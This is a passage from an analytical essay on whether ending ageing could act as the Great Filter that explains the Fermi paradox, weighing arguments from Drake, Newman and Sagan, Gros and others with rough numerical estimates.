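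Civilisations might also be hiding from us, an idea known as the zoo hypothesis. Ian Crawford thinks this is the most plausible way to reconcile many civilisations with an empty sky, but he doubts that they would all obey the same rules. He therefore leans towards the view that technological civilisations are very rare, probably because of one of the biological steps.

The philosophical argument in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010) supports the opposite conclusion. If the filter is ahead, many more civilisations reach our stage than if it is behind. Some philosophers hold that we should favour theories under which more observers like us exist, in proportion to their number. Suppose one theory predicts a million civilisations at our stage and another predicts one. Someone who had thought the second theory a thousand times more likely would then think the first a thousand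 times more likely. Grace examined three rival principles for such reasoning, at most one of which can be correct. Two reliably raised the estimated risk of human extinction, and the third did so only under some assumptions. Philosophers do not agree on any of the three, so the result is only a reason not to dismiss a future filter, and it does not show what that filter would be.

Physical evidence could help show where the filter lies. Wilman and colleagues expect that if it lies ahead, telescopes will find many planets with signs of life and few or none with signs of technology. Ian Crawford suggests searching lunar soil for specks of unusual alloys. Any civilisation that mined its own asteroids would produce such debris, and starlight would push the smallest pieces out into the galaxy. The specks could reveal even long-dead civilisations that never left their own planetary systems.

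## Could immortality be the Great Filter?

A future filter has to stop almost every civilisation for good, before it spreads, and leave nothing that we would have noticed. In the 1970s a few astronomers considered how immortality would affect civilisations, and two of them thought it might keep a civilisation at home because of caution and birth control, not failing science. The idea that ending ageing stops a civilisation's science, and so keeps it from the stars, is informal speculation that nobody seems to have published in full. The astronomers' arguments come closest to it.

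### Immortals who signal and immortals who stay at home

Drake (1980), the radio astronomer behind the Drake equation, thought that most civilisations probably become immortal. In *A Speculation on the Influence of Biological Immortality on SETI* (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), he defined immortality as the indefinite preservation of a living being's growing store of memories. This could be done by ending ageing or by moving an old brain's memories into a young one. Immortals could still die in accidents, so he expected them to have a "fantastic obsession with safety". They might give up aircraft, because a falling one could kill people on the ground, and they would probably stop fighting wars. Once their population reached its best size, they would allow a birth only when somebody died.

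Drake did not expect immortals to fall silent, because they would run out of amusements in their own planetary system and want to follow the adventures of others. They would also worry about threats from other planets, however remote. Some might hide, but he thought their safest course was to broadcast the secret of immortality so that other civilisations had it too. They would be in no hurry, so they could use a weak transmitter and concentrate its power in a very narrow band. A signal 0.001 hertz wide needs at least 1,000 seconds to carry any information. Astronomers would have to check about ten trillion channels to search a reasonable part of the radio spectrum for such signals.

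He also argued that immortals should be the easiest to find, because long-lived civilisations accumulate. Suppose one civilisation appears in the galaxy each year, the rate Drake used, and only one in 1,000 becomes immortal. If mortal civilisations stay detectable for 10,000 years and immortal ones for a billion, the galaxy now holds about 10,000 detectable mortal civilisations and a million immortal ones.

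If Drake is right, immortality makes it harder to explain why we have detected no alien signals. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, argue that if intelligent life is common, the absence of contact implies an upper limit on how long technological civilisations last. A civilisation that stagnates in good health may transmit for a billion years, long after one that destroyed itself would have stopped. But astronomers have not searched enough to rule out Drake's slow, faint signals.

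In their report *Galactic Civilizations* (1978; journal version 1981), Newman and Sagan expected immortals to stay at home. They listed immortality among the social obstacles to colonisation that might apply everywhere, crediting the idea to a 1975 private communication from D. Kevles. They noticed that people readily imagine starships travelling at almost the speed of light but assume that biology will hardly change. They suggested that the wish to colonise other worlds may itself be a quest for immortality, which immortals would not need.

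Newman and Sagan then argued from natural selection. Immortals would have to limit births more strictly than mortals, and interstellar travel must be more dangerous than staying at home. If caution is partly inherited, the bold would die off and leave a population with "a profound commitment to stasis". But they assumed that people who care most about long life and people who care less leave equal numbers of descendants. That assumption fails once anybody can leave, because births on a full planet only replace deaths, while settlers on an empty one can have as many children as they like. Selection would then favour the people who left. If 1,000 settlers increased by 0.1% a year, they would number 8 billion after about 16,000 years.

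Immortals might not be much more cautious either. A voyage with a 10% risk of death shortens life by an average of 100 years for someone who can expect 1,000 more, and by four years for a mortal with 40 left. The immortal loses 25 times as many years, but both lose a tenth of their remaining life, and it is unclear which comparison would matter to them. A long life also makes the journey easier. *A Less Terrifying Universe* (Corbet, 2025) cites design studies for fusion rockets that could in theory reach 12% of the speed of light. At that speed, the nearest star is about 35 years away, which is most of a career today but a small part of a 1,000-year life.

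Caution is an even weaker reason not to send machines, since nobody's life is at risk on the way. Corbet suggests that a civilisation might fear what a vast number of intelligent, self-copying probes could turn into, or might grow bored if each new discovery resembled the last. People obsessed with safety might well share that fear, but every civilisation would have to share it for it to explain the Great Filter.

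### How slowly settlers might spread

Newman and Sagan's report is more about limits on births than immortality. They modelled how such limits would affect colonisation, which they treated as diffusion, like ink spreading through water. In their model, old worlds are full and need all their resources to maintain themselves, so only planets on the frontier send out settlers. They assumed that the population grows by 0.01% a year and that one person in 100 million emigrates each year.

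On those figures, the frontier advances one light year in roughly 300,000 years, which is slower than the Voyager spacecraft. Settlers from the nearest civilisation would take about 30 million years to reach Earth and would occupy more than 200,000 planetary systems on the way. If their population did not grow at all, they would only thin out as they spread, and the journey would take about 13 billion years. That is roughly the age of the universe, so Newman and Sagan concluded that strict zero growth would by itself explain why nobody has come.

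But zero growth would have to apply to the settlers as well as to the people at home. Immortals have a strong reason to limit births on a crowded planet, but not on an empty one. If settlers filled each new planet and stopped growing only when it was full, the 30-million-year figure would apply, and many civilisations could have had that much time. Newman and Sagan answered this objection by supposing that few civilisations last that long, and that the motives of any that did would have changed beyond recognition.

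### The version that blames science

The argument about science replaces caution with ignorance. People might want to travel to the stars and never learn how. As a chain of claims, it runs:

1. Every civilisation ends ageing.
2. It does so before it can spread to other stars.
3. Generational turnover then collapses.
4. Science stops altogether.
5. No group within the civilisation escapes.
6. None of this shows from the Earth.

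**Every civilisation would have to end ageing.** Drake thought immortality was as inevitable as the cure for polio. That is a reasonable guess about humans, who already spend a great deal on staying alive, but other species may care less about their individual members. Corbet points out that this makes a longer lifespan a poor measure of progress, and that some intelligence might belong to a group rather than to its members. A species organised like an ant colony might care as little about preserving each worker as we do about preserving each skin cell. Corbet's own explanation of the empty sky avoids this problem. He proposes that technology everywhere levels off at limits set by physics, which would apply to every species whatever its biology or customs.

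For immortality to be the Great Filter, civilisations must end ageing before they can spread to other stars. Humans have already launched spacecraft that are leaving the Solar System, though nobody yet knows how to stop ageing. At the speed of one of them, New Horizons, a probe would take about 100,000 years to reach the nearest star. Corbet thinks that travel to the nearest stars may be possible even with current technology, though exceptionally hard and slow. Founding a colony that can found others is much harder, and nobody knows how many years of research it would take. If it takes a century or two, some civilisations would surely found such colonies before they ended ageing, and stagnating later would not stop them from spreading.

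**Generational turnover collapses.** Births would have to fall sooner or later. Newman and Sagan cite the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner's calculation that if a population like ours grew by 2% a year, even colonisation at the speed of light would prevent overcrowding for only about 500 years. But research posts could still change hands with fewer births, because people can retire or change fields. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, expects shrinking societies to hand much of their work to artificial intelligence. If that work included research, the pace of science would no longer depend on how many people were born.

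### Slow science is not enough

If a civilisation needed another 500 years of progress at today's pace before it could settle other stars, and ending ageing made its science 1,000 times slower, it would need 500,000 years instead. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) puts the age of the galaxy's disc at about 10 billion years, so the delay would be about 0.005% of the disc's age.

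| How many times slower science becomes | Time to make 500 years of today's progress | Share of 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12,500 years | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 500,000 years | 0.005% |
| 25,000 | 12.5 million years | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1.5 billion years | 15% |

The factor of 25 assumes that only death ends careers and that science slows in proportion to the fall in turnover. If people were as careful as Drake's immortals and only one in a million died each year, the factor would be 25,000. Science would have to become 3 million times slower to use up the 1.5 billion years that the Earth should remain habitable. Planck's principle in its purest form would therefore cause only a tiny delay on the galaxy's timescale.

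A complete stop needs some further cause, such as a threshold below which research collapses. Dougan comes closest to proposing one when he suggests that an ageing or shrinking population may lose the "critical mass" of innovators and labourers that complex technology requires. But he doesn't estimate the threshold, and he is describing a population that shrinks. An ageless population of fixed size would have more working scientists than today's, although few of them would be new. Extending the straight lines that Cui and his co-authors fitted to research fields does lead to a halt, but only far beyond the range of their data.

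Research would also come to a standstill if a society forgot things as fast as it discovered them. Ending ageing should help prevent this, because experts would live for centuries. The population would also still turn over. If one person in 1,000 died each year, only about one in 22,000 of the original population would be alive after 10,000 years. Nielsen also argues that a very old civilisation could reshape the planets around its own star and watch life develop on them, and he thinks it would probably change because of everything it learned.

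A long delay could still act as a filter if something killed the civilisation while it waited. Suppose the chance of an unrecoverable disaster is 1 in 36,000 each year. Then 98.6% of civilisations would survive 500 years, but only about one in a million would survive 500,000. Slow science would then leave almost no civilisations in the sky even if progress never stopped, and this combination of delay and disaster is harder to dismiss as a filter than stagnation alone.

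This explanation works only if nearly all civilisations face the same danger. If the yearly risk were ten times lower for just 1% of them, a quarter of that group would survive the 500,000 years, so 2,500 out of a million civilisations would go on to spread. The danger would also have to come from the civilisations themselves, since natural catastrophes that wipe out a whole species are too rare. Drake expected immortals to give up war. That would remove one such danger, but not the risk of an accident with a powerful technology.

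### Groups that keep their turnover

Not everyone in a civilisation would respond to immortality in the same way. Some people would refuse treatment for religious or other reasons, and would go on dying and being replaced at the usual rate. Some countries might impose retirement ages or reserve research posts for newcomers. If such a group kept up its science, it would eventually have better technology than its neighbours, which would have to copy it or fall further behind.

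If 100 separate groups in a civilisation each have a 1% chance of keeping turnover going, the chance that they all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%, so 63% of such civilisations would escape stagnation. For all but one civilisation in a million to stagnate, each group's chance would have to be about one in 100 million. If each group instead has a fresh 1% chance every thousand years, the chance that all 100 fail for 10,000 years is about one in 23,000.

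These figures assume that the groups act independently. A shared culture or a common market for treatment could make them all fail together, but if each civilisation had even a 1% chance of escaping, far too many would escape. Such joint failure would strengthen the filter only if its cause almost never varied from one civilisation to another.

The escaping group could be fairly small. Nielsen, writing about relativistic spaceflight, notes that if only 1% of humanity wanted to explore, that would still be 70 million people. He also objects to arguments that rest on the dangers of the voyage, because some people seek out danger. Ageless people would probably vary in the same way.

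A world government could remove that variety by force. In the discussion under *Against immortality*, one participant worries that an ageless global dictator might suppress talented opponents and stop them from organising. The participant finds historical data on dictators only somewhat reassuring because the concern is rare exceptions, such as a ruler in the most capable 2% who could hold a country for more than 1,000 years. Another replies that dictators run a high risk of violent death, while their opponents would live on, multiply and pool their resources.

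Even the dictator the pessimist fears would only delay science. A ruler with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. A permanent halt would require every successor to keep the same policy, which again raises Hanson's problem that the ban must never lapse. A dictator with rivals abroad would also have a reason to keep some scientists at work, so the danger is greatest when no rivals are left.

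### Whether stagnation would show

A civilisation that never leaves home is hard to see, so the claim that we would not notice a stagnant one is the easiest to accept. But a stagnant civilisation keeps the technology it has, some of which might be detectable. Newman and Sagan noted that television and military radar already reveal our presence to anyone listening from near enough. Corbet reports an estimate that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect a civilisation like ours from about 650 light years away. It might detect planetary radar from several thousand light years away.

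If future surveys find no signals, that could therefore count against the idea, at least for civilisations that stopped advancing at about our level. The evidence would be weaker if immortals leaked fewer signals, as Drake expected of some immortals and of technically advanced mortals. Finding one old, quiet civilisation would show that stagnation can happen, but not that it nearly always does or that ageless people cause it.

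### Other ways for civilisations to stagnate

Several other proposals also keep civilisations at home without relying on ageing, and they show what any such theory needs. Gros (2005), in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, asked what happens if civilisations switch between phases of expansion and stagnation. In his equations, expanding civilisations found colonies at a rate *g*, die out at a rate *e*<sub>E</sub> and become stagnant at a rate *c*<sub>E</sub>. Stagnant ones die out at a rate *e*<sub>S</sub> and start to expand again at a rate *c*<sub>S</sub>. The galaxy does not fill up as long as

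*g* − *e*<sub>E</sub> < *c*<sub>E</sub> × *e*<sub>S</sub>/(*e*<sub>S</sub> + *c*<sub>S</sub>).

The fraction on the right is the chance that a stagnant civilisation dies out before it resumes expanding. Suppose a phase of expansion lasts 10,000 years on average. If half of stagnant civilisations die out, the galaxy stays unfilled only if each expanding civilisation founds fewer than one colony every 20,000 years, after subtracting colonies that die. If only one in 1,000 dies out, the limit is one colony every 10 million years. If none ever dies out, any net growth eventually fills the galaxy.

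Gros concluded that long stagnant phases with short bursts of expansion could explain the absence of alien visitors, and human societies do change their character within a few thousand years. But his equations make it harder to argue that immortality is the Great Filter. A safe, peaceful society of immortals would be among the least likely to die out, so it would have the most time to start expanding. In his model, immortality could be the filter only if the stagnation were permanent.

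Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that fast growth uses up resources, so civilisations either collapse or learn to grow slowly, as many human societies have done. Those that grow slowly could still settle other planets but would not have reached us yet. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) favours the same explanation. An ageless society with few births would fit this explanation well. However, Haqq-Misra and Baum cite estimates that a fast-growing civilisation could cross the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. A slow-growing one would take 10 billion years only if it spread 100 to 10,000 times more slowly.

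Slow growth may also leave gaps. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes Landis's proposal that colonisation spreads like water seeping through porous rock. If too few colonies go on to found others, whole regions stay empty, and we may live in one of them. Not every colony has to lose interest in expanding, so partial stagnation among the ageless could be enough to leave our region empty, though the colonies around us would still have to resist expanding for billions of years.

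*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) applies research on cities to whole civilisations. Measures such as patents, wages and total energy use grow roughly as *N*<sup>1.2</sup>, where *N* is a city's population, so doubling the population multiplies them by about 2.3. This growth leads to a crisis unless an innovation resets it, and the crises come closer together as the population rises. With an exponent of 1.2, a tenfold larger population shortens the interval between them by 37%. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation connected by the internet behaves like one huge city, and that eventually a crisis arrives before the next innovation and the civilisation burns out, unless it sees the danger and chooses stability over growth.

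Ending ageing could hasten such a civilisation's burnout or help prevent it. The civilisation would burn out sooner if its population kept growing while its science slowed, but limiting births would remove part of what drives the crises. Wong and Bartlett's stable civilisations give up cosmic expansion by choice, much as Newman and Sagan's immortals do.

Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, reply that what holds for cities need not hold for a whole civilisation. They think the historical collapses Wong and Bartlett mention, such as Angkor and Babylon, were regional reorganisations. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half flourished. They need to show only that continued growth has a non-negligible chance, not that it is likely. The same reply applies equally to immortality.

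Dougan's depopulation filter depends only on low birth rates. He calculates that if women had 1.35 children on average, the world's population would fall to 10 million by about 2550 and to 10,000 by about 3000. He sees no reason why aliens would behave differently, which is a bold inference from a few decades of human fertility. Ending ageing would greatly slow this decline. If one person in 1,000 died each year and nobody had any more children, 8 billion people would take about 13,600 years to fall to 10,000. Dougan lists longer life among the remedies people will consider, but he expects them to reject artificial population growth on ethical grounds. Few people today would consider it unethical to stay alive, so immortality looks more like a remedy for his filter than a filter itself.

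### Why a delay matters less than a stop

Even if immortality cannot explain why we see no alien civilisations, it might slow our own science. If a civilisation that keeps doing research eventually acquires every important technology, a temporary slowdown would only delay their arrival. A permanent stop would be worse, because the civilisation would lose everything it would otherwise have learned.

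Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a billion years ahead of it, and that 500 more years of progress would make life ten times as good as now. If that progress took 500,000 years instead, people would lose at most 0.045% of the total value of that future. If progress stopped today, they would lose 90%. The expected loss from a 1% chance of a permanent stop would therefore be at least 20 times the loss from a certain 500,000-year delay. These figures give everyone's life the same weight whenever they live, but the delay would still be a great loss to the many billions of people who lived during it.

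Delaying progress might even help. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord examines what happens if all progress arrives a year early. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because the Sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final, higher quality. If progress itself causes the end, for example through a technology that destroys humanity, the end also comes a year sooner, so people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain nothing in return.

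Slower progress reverses both results. If the end date is fixed, we lose good years at the end, but if progress causes the end, we gain extra years now. Slower progress would also give people more time to work out how to survive dangerous inventions. Ord does not try to settle which kind of ending is more likely. He stresses that his argument is about the timing of progress and does not challenge the case that progress is better than stasis. A society that stopped learning might avoid inventing its own destruction, but it would still be on Earth when the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. One that only slowed down would have more than a billion years to find a way to leave.

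This affects how cautious we should be about treatments for ageing. A participant in the discussion under *Against immortality* argues that waiting 200 years would condemn billions of people to early deaths, and that this would be a mistake if it lowered the risk of a permanent dictatorship only from 0.4% to 0.39%, numbers made up for illustration. But in the billion-year example, cutting the risk of losing 90% of the future by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 900,000 years of life at today's quality, while waiting would lose at most 200 years. Anyone who gives people in the distant future much less weight will reach the opposite conclusion. So will anyone who doubts that a dictatorship could last a billion years, or that waiting would make one less likely.
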